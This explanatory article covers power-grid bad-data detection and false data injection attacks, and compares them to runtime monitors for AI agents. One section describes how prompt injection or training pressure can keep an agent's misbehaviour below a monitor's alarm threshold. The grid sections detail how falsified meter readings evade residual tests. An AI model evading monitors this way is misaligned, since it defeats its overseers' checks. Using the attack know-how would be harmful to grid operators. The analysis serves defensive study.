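# Runtime anomaly monitors for AI agents and the record of bad-data detection in power grids

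## How a grid checks its meters and how an AI agent is watched

Bad-data detection is a statistical test that the control room of an electric power grid uses to check its meter readings before relying on them. Engineers have worked on such tests since about 1970, chiefly to catch meters that fail. Liu, Ning and Reiter first reported in 2009 that someone who knows the equations behind the test can falsify readings without changing its result, and they gave the full account in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011). Researchers have looked for countermeasures ever since.

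A similar problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers run automatic monitors to catch harmful or mistaken behaviour by these agents. Like the grid's test, such a monitor raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. An outside attacker may try to keep an agent's misbehaviour below that threshold, and training may also make a model more likely to misbehave in ways that score below it. How much the builders of these monitors can learn from power grids depends on how each kind of detector works.

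### Why a control room estimates the state of the grid

Operators can monitor a transmission grid only through its instruments. Units in power plants and substations collect data on voltages, power flows and switch positions and send it to the control centre through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. Each collection cycle takes from a few seconds to several minutes, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the North American blackout of 2003. The meters cover only some of the equipment, their readings are all slightly noisy, and occasionally a meter breaks.

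State estimation computes the condition of the whole grid from these redundant, slightly noisy readings. The "state" is usually the size and phase angle of the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators and customers connect. The phase angle describes the timing of a bus's alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. From these values, the control room can calculate the flow on every line, including lines without a meter.

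The method grew out of a failed attempt in the mid-1960s to calculate the grid's flows directly from live measurements, as Anjan Bose recounts in the foreword to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations* (2024). The calculation would not converge because the readings were noisy. Fred Schweppe of MIT realised that engineers could instead look for the voltages that best match the readings in the least-squares sense. This always gave an answer, and extra meters made the answer more accurate.

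Much of the control room's work now depends on the state estimate. Operators feed it into contingency analysis, which simulates what would happen if a particular line, transformer or generator failed next. North American standards require a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities run one every five, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024). For a territory as large as the western grid, one run may simulate more than 9,000 possible failures, all starting from the state estimate. Operators also make rough checks themselves, such as whether the power flowing into a bus equals the power flowing out. But when the estimator fails to produce a valid solution, operations "almost come to standstill", in the words of Vinnakota and Nuthalapati, and real-time electricity markets can stop until a backup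 takes over.

An important estimator was effectively out of service for most of the four hours before the 2003 blackout, which hit an area with about 50 million people. At about 12:15 on 14 August, the estimator at MISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the Midwest, returned a solution that disagreed with the readings by more than the acceptable margin, because the grid model still included a 230-kilovolt line that had gone out of service. An analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the error but forgot to switch the trigger back on, and went to lunch. By the time staff noticed, around 14:40, another line had tripped without the model being updated, and the estimator failed again. Full automatic operation resumed at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures started. The Task Force concluded that MISO had been unable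 to give early warnings that afternoon. It also named other causes, including overgrown trees. MISO regarded the software as still under development.

### From readings to a residual

To compare readings with one another, the estimator needs a measurement model: the equations that give the expected reading of each meter for any state of the grid. The exact equations are nonlinear. Engineers often replace them with a linear approximation, the DC power flow model, which considers only real power and usually leaves the voltage angles as the unknowns. It has the form

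z = Hx + e

where x is the list of n unknown state variables, z is the list of m readings, and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a matrix with one row for each meter. Its entries follow from the layout of the grid and the impedances of the lines. There are normally many more readings than unknowns.

Some meters are more precise than others, so the estimator gives each reading a weight of 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of that meter's noise. It then chooses the state x̂ that minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between the readings and the model. If W is the matrix with these weights on its diagonal, the solution is

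x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

To solve the nonlinear equations, the software linearises them around a first guess, calculates a correction, and repeats these steps until the answer barely changes.

The residual is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state implies, r = z − Hx̂. Putting the formula for x̂ into this expression gives

r = Se, with S = I − H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

The true state x has dropped out, so good readings leave a residual that depends only on measurement errors. The same test can therefore be used whether the grid is at peak load or nearly idle. Multiplying by S keeps only the part of e that contradicts the model. The rest goes into the estimate x̂, where it looks like a change in the grid. The derivation also assumes that H is correct. When H is wrong, as it was at MISO in 2003, good readings can produce a large residual.

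Suppose three meters measure the same quantity and read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0, and each has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. There is one unknown, H is a column of three ones, and the least-squares estimate is the average, 10.0. The residuals are 0.1, −0.1 and 0. Their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 0.141.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The bad-data detector has to decide whether a residual of that size could come from ordinary noise. If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, the weighted sum of squared residuals,

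J = Σ (rᵢ/σᵢ)²

follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The subtraction reflects the fitting: with n unknowns to adjust, the estimator can always make n independent readings agree perfectly, and only the surplus readings provide a check. The control room picks a false-alarm rate α, and the threshold is the value that J exceeds with probability α when there is nothing wrong. *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) expresses this as an integral: the area under the chi-square curve from zero up to the threshold must equal 1 − α.

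The example has three readings and one unknown, which leaves two degrees of freedom. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chi-square table gives a threshold of 5.99, and J is only 2.0. Since the three meters are equally noisy, one can also use the plain norm, as Liu and colleagues do, and scale the threshold to 0.1 × √5.99, or about 0.245. The norm of 0.141 is below this threshold, so the detector raises no alarm.

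Now suppose the first meter breaks and reads 13.1, which is 3 too high. The average rises to 11.0 and the residuals become 2.1, −1.1 and −1.0. Their norm rises to 2.57, more than ten times the threshold, so the alarm sounds.

The choice of α is a compromise between false alarms and missed errors. At 5%, an estimator that runs every five minutes would produce about fourteen false alarms a day from noise alone. Lowering α to 1% raises the threshold in the example to 0.303, so the test misses some small errors it would have caught at 5%. Both thresholds are calculated entirely from the behaviour of healthy meters, without any description of the errors the detector is supposed to find. The test also requires redundant meters, because with one meter instead of three, the estimate would equal the reading and the residual would be zero, however wrong the meter was.

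### Finding the faulty meter

An alarm from the chi-square test does not identify the bad reading. For this, commercial software commonly uses the largest-normalised-residual test. Raw residuals would be a poor guide, because a meter with few others to check it can be badly wrong and still leave a small residual. The software therefore divides each residual by the standard deviation it would have under ordinary noise:

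rᵢᴺ = |rᵢ| / √Ωᵢᵢ

Here Ω = SR is the covariance matrix of the residuals, and R is the covariance matrix of the meter errors. Healthy meters rarely give a normalised residual above 3, a common threshold. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes a routine in which the software finds the largest normalised residual and, if it exceeds the threshold, removes that measurement and estimates the state again from the rest. The software repeats this until no normalised residual exceeds the threshold. Alternatively, it can keep the suspect reading and subtract the estimated error.

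When the first of the three meters reads 13.1, the normalised residuals are 25.7, 13.5 and 12.2. All are far above 3, because the bad reading has pulled the average away from the healthy meters, but the broken meter has the largest. Without it, the other two give an estimate of 9.95, with normalised residuals of 0.7. *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data* (Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi, 2022) restates the theorem that explains this result: when only one measurement is bad, no other measurement has a larger normalised residual.

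The theorem does not extend to several errors at once. Engineers call bad readings *interacting* when their residuals are significantly correlated, and *conforming* when the errors also agree with each other, so that the laws of the circuit still appear to hold. If the first two meters both read 3 too high, the readings are 13.1, 12.9 and 10.0, and the norm of 2.45 triggers the alarm. But the average is now 12.0, so the largest normalised residual, 24.5, belongs to the third meter, and the software discards the only meter that works. The two faulty meters agree closely on 13.0, so the test passes and the control room gets a wrong estimate with no alarm.

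Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues give a less obvious example in a textbook network of three buses. Two meters at bus 3 each read 0.1 too high (in the scaled units that power engineers use). One measures the flow from bus 3 towards bus 2, and the other measures the total power entering the grid at bus 3. Because both are wrong by the same amount, power still balances at that bus. The largest normalised residual, 5.81, belongs to an accurate meter at the far end of the line between the two buses. The faulty flow meter comes second with 5.56, and the other faulty meter has only 2.76, which would not have looked suspicious. The problem also occurs outside contrived networks. The same researchers cite an analysis in which about 10% of all possible errors in a pair of interacting measurements caused the test to flag a third, healthy one.

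Power engineers knew of this problem by the 1980s and developed several remedies. One, hypothesis testing identification, starts with a group of suspect readings and tests each one, but it can fail if the group leaves out a bad reading. Other methods search through combinations of suspects. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues propose deleting one suspect and recalculating the normalised residuals of the others. In the three-bus network, deleting the second faulty meter raises the faulty flow meter's residual to 7.70, higher than the healthy meter's residual after any single deletion.

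All of this helps to decide which reading to distrust after an alarm. Liu and colleagues observe that the older methods for interacting errors all first detect bad data by checking whether the norm of the residual exceeds a threshold. If it does not, they do not search for a faulty meter.

### AI agents and what a monitor can read

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) defines an agent as a system built around a large language model that can take in information from its surroundings, plan and carry out actions, call outside tools or run code, and update its memory based on the results. This definition excludes chatbots that only converse. The distinction matters because agents often hold real permissions. If an agent can modify files, query databases and send requests to other systems, a single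 bad reasoning step can cause a data leak or a change that nobody can undo.

A runtime monitor watches an agent while it works and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. The problems it can catch depend primarily on the data it reads. The easiest data to obtain is usually the record of the agent's actions, which includes the tools it called, the commands it ran, and the results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that reads only such records. It needs almost no resources to run, but it cannot detect a tool call with the wrong content if the call executes normally.

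Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can check this text as it appears. The one in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) passes every step to a second language model and halts the first model if a step fails inspection. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that had only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that had the chain of thought.

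A monitor can also read a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce each word. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) applies this method to agents. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet generally does not have.

Like the bad-data detector, these monitors have a model of normal behaviour, a score that measures departure from it, and a threshold for the alarm. In the grid, H provides the model, J is the score, and the chi-square distribution supplies the threshold. For an agent, the model may be a set of rules, a written list of errors that a second language model looks for, or a pattern learned from earlier runs. The score may be a count of violations or an estimated probability of misconduct. Physics does not determine what command an agent should issue next, and the score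 has no standard distribution that would supply a threshold. Developers can still choose a false-alarm rate, but they have to find the matching threshold by running the monitor on ordinary tasks and counting the alarms.

### Random faults and adaptive adversaries

Random faults don't depend on the test meant to catch them. A meter drifts or a data link corrupts a number for reasons unrelated to the matrix S, so a detector that caught most such faults last year will probably catch most of them next year. Much the same is true when an agent misreads a file or picks the wrong tool by mistake.

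An adaptive adversary knows or learns how the detector works and changes its behaviour accordingly. The false-alarm rate still holds against such an adversary because it concerns only honest readings, but the detection rate does not, because it was measured on accidental errors and the adversary can choose different ones. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) wrote in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* that power-grid bad-data detectors, which engineers designed for random outliers, may stop some basic attacks but fail against an intelligent attacker.

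An outsider can play this part with an AI agent by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read (prompt injection) and wording them so that the resulting actions look routine. Adaptation can also come from training pressure, which pushes a model toward whatever behaviour scores well. If developers penalise a model each time a monitor raises an alarm, training favours any behaviour that avoids the alarm, including both good conduct and misconduct that the monitor misses. Nobody has to intend this result, and the model does not need a description of the monitor, because the penalties carry information about where the threshold lies.

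## Falsified readings that fit the model

In 2009 Liu and colleagues found that all existing methods for detecting bad meter readings in power grids relied on the assumption that when bad measurements occur, the squared differences between the readings and their estimates "often become significant", a phrase they quoted from a 2007 paper by Lin and Pan. This is reasonable for a meter that fails on its own, because its reading will usually contradict those of the meters around it. Falsified readings are a kind of interacting error, but the methods developed for such errors depend on the same assumption, because they too start searching only after an alarm.

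Dán and Sandberg note in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that power engineers had long known that residual analysis misses certain errors. Liu and colleagues cite work from 1989 on mistakes in the modelled layout of a grid that this analysis cannot reveal. They say they were the first to study the weakness from an attacker's point of view and to show that someone could exploit it systematically.

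### Why the residual does not change

Suppose someone adds a list of alterations, a, to the honest readings z, so that the control room receives z + a. The entry in a is zero for every meter left alone. Now suppose that a has the form

a = Hc

where c is any list of n numbers, one for each state variable. The estimator applies its usual formula to the altered readings:

x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

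The last step works because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW multiplied by H gives the identity matrix. The new residual is therefore

rₐ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The two Hc terms cancel, so the estimate is off by exactly c but every residual is unchanged, not only the norm. The weighted sum J and the normalised residuals are therefore unchanged too, and if the honest readings pass the test, the altered ones also pass.

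Hc is the amount by which the readings would change if the state of the grid really moved by c. As Dán and Sandberg explain, the altered readings therefore correspond to a physical state the grid could be in, apart from ordinary measurement noise. No part of the alteration contradicts the model, so SHc = 0, where S is the matrix from the residual formula.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, the size of c has no limit, so an attacker who can make such an alteration at all can make the resulting error as large as they like. They also prove that no other kind of alteration leaves the residual exactly as it was. This helps explain why the test works well on ordinary faults. To escape it completely, several meters would have to go wrong together in exactly the proportions the grid's equations require, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

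In the three-meter example, H is a column of ones, so an alteration of the form Hc adds the same number to every reading. The table shows the effect of one, two or all three meters reading 3 too high. The alarm threshold is 0.245.

| Meters reading 3 too high | Readings | Estimate | Norm of the residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.141 | No |
| One | 13.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.0 | 2.57 | Yes |
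| Two | 13.1, 12.9, 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.45 | Yes |
| Three | 13.1, 12.9, 13.0 | 13.0 | 0.141 | No |

Each additional false reading makes the estimate worse, but the norm does not keep rising. When all three readings are false, the estimate is furthest from the truth and the norm is back to its original value.

### Why a stricter test does not help

Lowering the threshold for J enough to catch the falsified readings would cause frequent false alarms. In the example, those readings give J = 2.0, so the threshold would have to be below 2.0. With two degrees of freedom, ordinary noise pushes J above 2.0 about 37% of the time, so an estimator that runs every five minutes would produce more than a hundred false alarms a day.

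An alteration that fits the model adds nothing to the residual, so J follows the same chi-square distribution with it as without it. The probability of an alarm on falsified readings therefore equals the false-alarm rate, α, and changing α cannot separate falsified readings from unaltered ones. At 5%, the alarm sounds in about one in twenty runs on either kind of data, and operators cannot tell the alarms on falsified data from the usual false ones.

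Better methods for identifying the faulty meter do not help either, even if the software runs them without waiting for an alarm. Removing any one of the readings 13.1, 12.9 and 13.0 leaves two that still agree on a value close to 13. The same is true in a full-sized grid, because deleting a meter removes one row from H and the matching entry from a, and the remaining entries of a still equal the remaining rows of H times c. After a search deletes suspect meters and recalculates the residuals, the remaining readings will fit as well as unfalsified ones would.

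If the true quantity had risen from 10 to 13, three meters that had not been tampered with could have given exactly the readings in the last row of the table. Any test that uses only the current readings and H would therefore return the same result for the attack and the real change. To tell them apart, the control room needs more information, such as a reading that the attacker cannot alter, a record of earlier readings, or a fact about the grid that the attacker does not know.

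### How many meters an attacker would have to alter

The theorem does not establish how much work such an alteration would take. Each nonzero entry in Hc corresponds to a meter whose reading has to change, and a large grid could have hundreds of them. Liu and colleagues counted them in simulations on five standard IEEE test systems, with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. In each simulation, meters measured the real power entering the grid at every bus and the real power flowing on every line, for a total of 1,122 meters in the largest network. The unknowns were the voltage angles.

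In every network, whatever its size, altering four meters was enough to cause some undetected error. In the largest network, four meters were less than 0.4% of the total. The researchers attributed this to the structure of H. Distant parts of a grid usually have no direct connection, so H is mostly zeros, and a change in one voltage angle affects only a few nearby readings.

The figure of four applies to an attacker who can choose the meters and accepts any resulting error. The researchers also counted the meters an attacker would have to alter to shift each state variable by a set amount while leaving the rest of the estimate correct. The median was about ten. Some variables took many more, but always fewer than 35 in the 118-bus network and fewer than 40 in the 300-bus network. When the other variables were allowed to change too, shifting any single variable in the 300-bus network took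 at most 27 meters. Shifting ten chosen variables at once, with the rest left correct, took between 55 and 140.

The size of the error made little difference to these counts. In their 2009 paper, Liu and colleagues set the false values at 100 times the true estimates, and in 2011 they used errors only twice as large as the estimates, but the medians were about the same. This follows from the formula, because multiplying c by 50 multiplies every entry of Hc by 50, so the attack alters the same meters.

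An attacker who cannot choose which meters to compromise needs far more of them. In what they call "blind trials", Liu and colleagues drew sets of meters at random and checked whether each set allowed any undetected error. In the 300-bus network, a random 30% of the meters was enough about six times in ten, and success was close to certain above 40%. In the 118-bus network, 30% was enough only about one time in ten, and near-certainty took 60%. In both networks, the chance of an undetected error in a particular variable passed six in ten only when the set included more than 70% of the meters. The researchers conclude that such an attacker would need 30 to 70% of the meters for a reasonable chance of success. The probabilities are approximate because the researchers ran only 100 trials for each set size in the two largest networks, and as few as 20 for each particular variable in the 300-bus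 network.

They also prove that any set of more than m − n meters, where m − n is the number of surplus readings, allows some undetected error. In the 300-bus network that means more than 822 meters, or about 73%, but the random sets usually succeeded with far fewer. In the three-meter example, m − n is 2, and an undetected error requires all three meters.

The counts of four and about ten are thus best cases for the attacker, and the blind trials show how much depends on the choice of meters. The simulations measure the layout of the five networks. They don't further test whether the detector can be fooled, since the proof already shows that any alteration of the form Hc fools it. Full metering probably makes the counts somewhat high for real grids, where meters cover only some of the equipment, because with fewer meters the same shift in the estimate requires the same number of alterations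 or fewer.

The larger reservation is that the same linear model both produced the simulated readings and checked them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this model becomes inaccurate in large grids, where an attack based on it may have only a limited effect. They add that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the grid and access to its meters. Their 2009 paper warned of possible blackouts over large areas, but the 2011 version concludes that real-world constraints strictly limit these attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

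### Errors hidden within tolerated noise

Many of the random sets of meters did not allow an alteration of the exact form Hc. An attacker limited to such a set can still cause a smaller error, because the threshold has to leave room for noise. If the honest readings give a residual r whose norm is below the threshold τ, the altered readings will still pass as long as

‖a − Hc‖ ≤ τ − ‖r‖

The left side measures how far the alteration departs from a perfect fit, and the right side is the margin left below the threshold. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised false data injection attack.

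Someone who can alter only the first of the three meters can raise its reading by about 0.14, or lower it by about 0.44, before the norm reaches 0.245. The two limits differ because the unaltered reading was already slightly high. Either way, the estimate moves by less than 0.15, compared with 3 when all three readings change together.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for a given set of meters that allows no perfect fit, the largest possible error is proportional to the margin left below the threshold. Lowering the threshold therefore limits these errors, but it also causes more false alarms.

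In simulations on the same five networks, the researchers let the attacker control at most 10% of the meters, chosen at random. The errors were larger in larger networks. When the unused room was a tenth of the threshold, the average maximum error across all state variables together was below 1 in the 9-bus network and above 10 in the 300-bus network. Most individual variables hardly moved. When the attacker controlled 10% of the meters, no variable in the 118-bus network shifted by more than 0.7 on average. In the 300-bus network, about 90% shifted by 2 or less, but a few shifted by as much as 8.5. The researchers set the threshold at 100 for all five networks purely for illustration, so these numbers are more useful for comparing variables and networks than for judging how large an error a real control room would miss.

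### From a linear to a nonlinear estimator

The proof above does not directly apply to the estimators control rooms typically use, which solve the nonlinear equations, but the underlying problem remains. Xiao and Weng (2026) explain it geometrically in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. In the nonlinear model, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where the function h replaces the matrix H. The values of h(x) for all possible states form a curved surface within the much larger space of all possible readings. When the meters are equally noisy, J is proportional to the squared distance between the actual readings and the nearest point on this surface.

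The test therefore measures how far the readings are from *some* possible state of the grid, which may not be the true one. An attacker can move the readings along the surface, from near one state to near another, without changing that distance. In the linear model the surface is flat, and adding Hc moves the readings along it. Xiao and Weng argue that newer detectors based on machine learning have the same limit if they score readings by how badly a learned model of normal data reconstructs them.

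An attacker may still have trouble staying on a curved surface. A straight step calculated from the linear model gradually moves off it, so larger alterations tend to produce larger residuals. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) therefore concludes that an attacker who relies on the linear model is more likely to set off the alarm. It adds that an attacker who knew the control room's current estimate could avoid this, but that the estimate is hard to get in practice. *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation* (Hug and Giampapa, 2012) also finds inherent strengths in nonlinear estimation, some of which come from the layout of the network, such as buses where no power enters or leaves the grid.

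The grid's nonlinearity is far from complete protection against falsified readings. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes simulations in which alterations based on the linear model often passed a nonlinear estimator's test. In one setting, the detector caught them with a probability of only 0.2, even though they significantly affected the estimate. Two earlier studies cited in the paper also found that such alterations worked in the nonlinear model. The amount of protection seems to depend on the size of the alteration and the condition of the grid. Such simulations do not include the other components of a commercial control-room system.

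### An experiment on control-room software

Teixeira and colleagues had already tried such alterations on real control-room software in 2010. The software, which they describe as state-of-the-art, used a nonlinear estimator and the largest-normalised-residual test, and they ran it on a simulated network of 14 substations, 27 buses and 40 branches. They changed the readings directly in the software's database, calculating the changes with a deliberately crude linear model that ignored reactive power, line resistance and the grid's current operating state.

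The researchers targeted the power flow reading for a line between two substations. The line had a nominal value of 260 MW, but in the simulation it was carrying only 14.8 MW, in the negative direction. For comparison, they first altered this reading alone. The software accepted errors of up to 20 MW, but above 30 MW it detected and removed the false reading.

They then altered seven readings at five substations so that the false values agreed with one another under the linear model. The table shows the results as the error increased in steps of 50 MW.

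| Error added to the target reading (MW) | Contingency warnings | Estimated flow (MW) | Gap between the estimate and the false reading (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −14.8 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 36.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 86.7 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 27 | 137.5 | 2.3 |
| 200 | – | no solution | – |

At 150 MW, the error was five times the size at which the software had caught the single altered reading, and more than half the line's nominal value. The software still raised no bad-data alarm, and its estimate showed power flowing in the wrong direction. The gap between the false reading and the estimate grew from 1.0 MW at the first step to 2.3 MW at the third, but was still too small to trigger the test. This growth is consistent with a straight step slowly leaving a curved surface.

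The estimator failed to converge at 200 MW, so the limit for this line lay between 150 and 200 MW, whereas the linear theory has no limit. Operators would certainly notice a failure to converge, because they would no longer have a valid estimate, but the failure does not identify any reading as false.

Operators might have noticed something sooner, because the contingency analysis, which starts from the estimate, gave 2 warnings before the alteration and 27 when the error reached 150 MW. Teixeira and colleagues did not know whether this increase came from the simplifications in their linear model. They point out that it could lead an operator to take corrective action, in this case against problems that did not exist. An operator might also become suspicious, because adding 100 MW to the target reading meant changing one of the other six readings from 40 MW to 314 MW. A jump of that size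 could attract attention even though the residual test does not compare readings with earlier ones. No operators took part in the experiment, so it cannot show which reaction is more likely.

The experiment shows, as the IEEE simulations could not, that a working nonlinear estimator with its own bad-data test can accept large errors calculated from a rough linear model. However, the evidence comes from one line in one simulated network, and the software gave every meter the same weight, which a control room with meters of different quality would not normally do. The researchers also wrote the false values straight into the database, so the experiment does not show how hard it would be for an outsider to reach it.

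The line they chose was not an especially easy target. Teixeira and colleagues used the linear model again to calculate how many readings an attacker would have to alter to falsify each reading in the network without setting off an alarm. About a third of the readings required three or four alterations, and another third required six to ten, compared with seven for their target. Many of the rest required more than 20, or could not be falsified this way because the software treats some values as fixed. When the researchers repeated the calculation with every possible meter installed, the numbers generally rose, but an attacker could still falsify every reading that was vulnerable before.

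## What the attacker must know and control

The proof that an alteration of the form Hc leaves the residual unchanged assumes that the attacker can calculate Hc and insert it into the readings. Calculating it requires knowing the current measurement model, and inserting it requires controlling enough meters or the data they send. An attacker might have this knowledge without the control, or the reverse, and much of the research since 2009 is about how little of each an attacker needs to succeed.

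### Access to enough readings

The number of readings an attacker needs depends on which meters the attacker does not control. If those meters can determine the state of the whole grid on their own, their readings will be inconsistent with any false state. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) restates an earlier theorem that an attacker can hide an alteration perfectly if and only if the grid would become unobservable without the attacker's meters, meaning that the remaining readings would no longer determine every state variable.

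The attacker cannot change the honest meters' readings, so Hc must be zero in their rows. If H̄ consists of those rows, then H̄c = 0 for some nonzero c. The honest meters would then read the same whether the state was x or x + c, so they cannot determine the state. In the three-meter example, any one honest meter determines the quantity, so the attacker needs all three. In a large grid, controlling a few meters around one bus can be enough.

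Reaching those meters is difficult. Liu and colleagues point out that many are in physically protected substations, and that an attacker would have to tamper with them there or change the data before the estimator uses it. But an attacker may need fewer break-ins than there are meters to alter. Teixeira and colleagues note that a single remote terminal unit, the device that sends a substation's data to the control centre, usually gathers all the readings there. To alter the seven readings in their software experiment, an outsider would have had to compromise five of these units. They also observed in 2010 that many readings travelled to control centres over unencrypted links.

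Copying readings as they cross the network is easier than falsifying them, which requires modifying the messages. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* therefore considers an attacker who can see every reading in the grid but alter only some of them.

### When the attacker's model is wrong

The grid's layout, and therefore H, changes often because crews take equipment out of service for daily maintenance and other equipment fails unexpectedly. According to Liu and colleagues, the current configuration is normally available only in the power companies' closely guarded control centres. An attacker's model is therefore likely to be out of date or partly guessed.

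Suppose the attacker uses H + ΔH instead of H, where ΔH is the error in the model. The alteration is then (H + ΔH)c. The part that fits the grid disappears from the residual as before, but the error does not:

rₐ = r + SΔHc

The extra term is proportional to c, so an error in the attacker's model again limits how large an attack can be without being detected. Noise may still hide a small alteration, but it will not hide a large one unless the error ΔHc also happens to be consistent with the grid's equations.

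In the three-meter example, an attacker might control all three meters but wrongly believe that the third responds only 90% as strongly as the others. To raise the estimate by about 1, the attacker adds 1, 1 and 0.9 to the readings. The norm of the residual rises from 0.141 to 0.163, still below the threshold of 0.245. To raise the estimate by about 3, the attacker adds 3, 3 and 2.7, and the norm reaches 0.283, which triggers the alarm. Adding 3 to every reading would not have triggered it.

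Pan, Teixeira and colleagues (2017), in *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, simulated this problem in a 14-bus network. Their attacker knew the layout and the position of every meter but had the line parameters wrong by up to 10, 20 or 30%. Such errors are plausible because an outsider may not know the exact length of a line, the type of conductor or the setting of a transformer. The attacker falsified five readings and blocked six. Detection was more likely when the alteration was larger, and much more likely when the parameter errors were larger.

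The researchers also compared a lack of knowledge with a lack of access. At the same probability of detection, an attacker with a perfect model and control of 10 of the 11 readings distorted the estimated loads more than one who controlled all 11 but whose model had parameter errors of up to 20%. The researchers conclude that utilities should protect the model. The comparison is narrow, though, because the well-informed attacker was missing only one reading. A perfect model did not make up for a serious lack of access. At a 10% chance of detection, the largest combined error in the load estimates was about 6 MW for an attacker with a perfect model and three readings, and about 3.5 MW with one reading.

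An outdated model of the grid can still work for an attacker. Teixeira and colleagues prove, for the linear model, that an alteration still fits after line parameters or operating conditions change, provided that the changes do not affect the power flow readings the attacker falsifies. Because an alteration can be confined to a small area, changes elsewhere may not matter. Their proof does not cover lines that have been switched off, but similar reasoning applies to many of them. If an alteration shifts the voltage angles at both ends of a line equally, it implies no change in the flow on that line, so the alteration fits whether or not the line is in service. Frequent reconfiguration is therefore a weaker obstacle when it happens away from the target.

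### Learning the model from the readings

An attacker may not need to obtain the model from the control centre. Untampered readings always lie close to some Hx, so a long enough record of them shows which combinations of readings the grid can produce. The attacker needs to know only these combinations, not the individual entries of H.

Kim and colleagues tested this in simulations with a nonlinear estimator. Their attacker learned from 1,000 sets of past readings and caused about as much error as an attacker who knew H. In the 118-bus network, a local attack required observing only about 2% of the meters. However, the simulated meters were very precise, and the simulations assumed that the grid's layout stayed the same. If an attacker could collect one sufficiently different set of readings a minute, 1,000 sets would take nearly 17 hours.

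*Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* examines attackers who have little time to learn from a grid's meter readings. A fully metered 118-bus network produces 490 readings at a time. Recording ten times that many sets of readings, at one set a minute, would take 4,900 minutes, or roughly 80 hours, and the grid's layout might well change before then. With shorter records, attacks based on earlier learning methods were often detected. The paper's own method did better by using only the patterns that the attacker could learn reliably, but this restricted the choice of alterations and could require the attacker to falsify more meters. Learning was also easier when the state of the grid varied more relative to the noise, so results from very precise simulated meters may be too favourable to the attacker.

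Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, worked out the minimum an attacker must know to be able to make every undetectable alteration. They used the linear model of a grid with a flow meter on every line. In that model, the residual test checks only whether the flow on each line multiplied by its reactance (its opposition to alternating current) adds up to zero around every closed loop of lines, with flows against the direction of travel counted as negative. The attacker must know these loops and the relative reactances of the lines in them. The attacker does not need to know about lines that belong to no loop, or the overall scale of the reactances within a connected group of loops.

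In simulations on the 118-bus network, which has 69 independent loops, Li and colleagues recovered these loop equations from readings alone. The overlap with the true equations stayed above 99% until the noise reached about 6% of the typical flow, and fell to about 91% at 10% noise, where four other methods reached between 84 and 87%. For the nonlinear model, they could recover the corresponding constraints only when they supplied the layout of the grid. Whether an attacker could do it from readings alone remains an open problem. These conditions are for finding *all* the undetectable alterations, and an attacker who wants only one can manage with less.

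Partial knowledge may also be enough to cause physical damage, at least in simulation. *Can Attackers with Limited Information Exploit Historical Data* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2017) modelled an attacker who knew everything about one part of a grid and nothing about the rest. The attacker used past loads, prices and generator schedules from inside that part to predict how the outside would respond. In the 24-bus and 118-bus test networks, the false readings led the dispatch software to reschedule generators and overload a chosen line, while showing that line within its limit. The attack did not need accurate predictions. But the attacker had to be inside the network long beforehand, and the simulated control centre followed its software's schedule without any operator questioning it.

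Li and colleagues call attacks based on past readings the most realistic threat to modern grids because they require so little information. This is a fair point about what the attacker must know, but even someone who has learned the model perfectly by eavesdropping still needs access to change the readings. An attacker's lack of knowledge also doesn't make the detector better. Xiao and Weng stress that the residual test's blind spot comes from the physics of the grid and the redundancy of the meters, and that it exists whether or not anyone knows how to use it.

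### Whether such an attacker would choose this method

Teixeira and colleagues questioned the practical importance of their own successful experiment. They had given the attacker a detailed model, a list of the available readings and the values the software treats as fixed, and access to several remote terminal units. They wrote that an attacker with these resources could most likely do more damage in other ways. Someone who has taken over a substation's equipment may be able to open its circuit breakers directly, without tricking an operator into a mistake.

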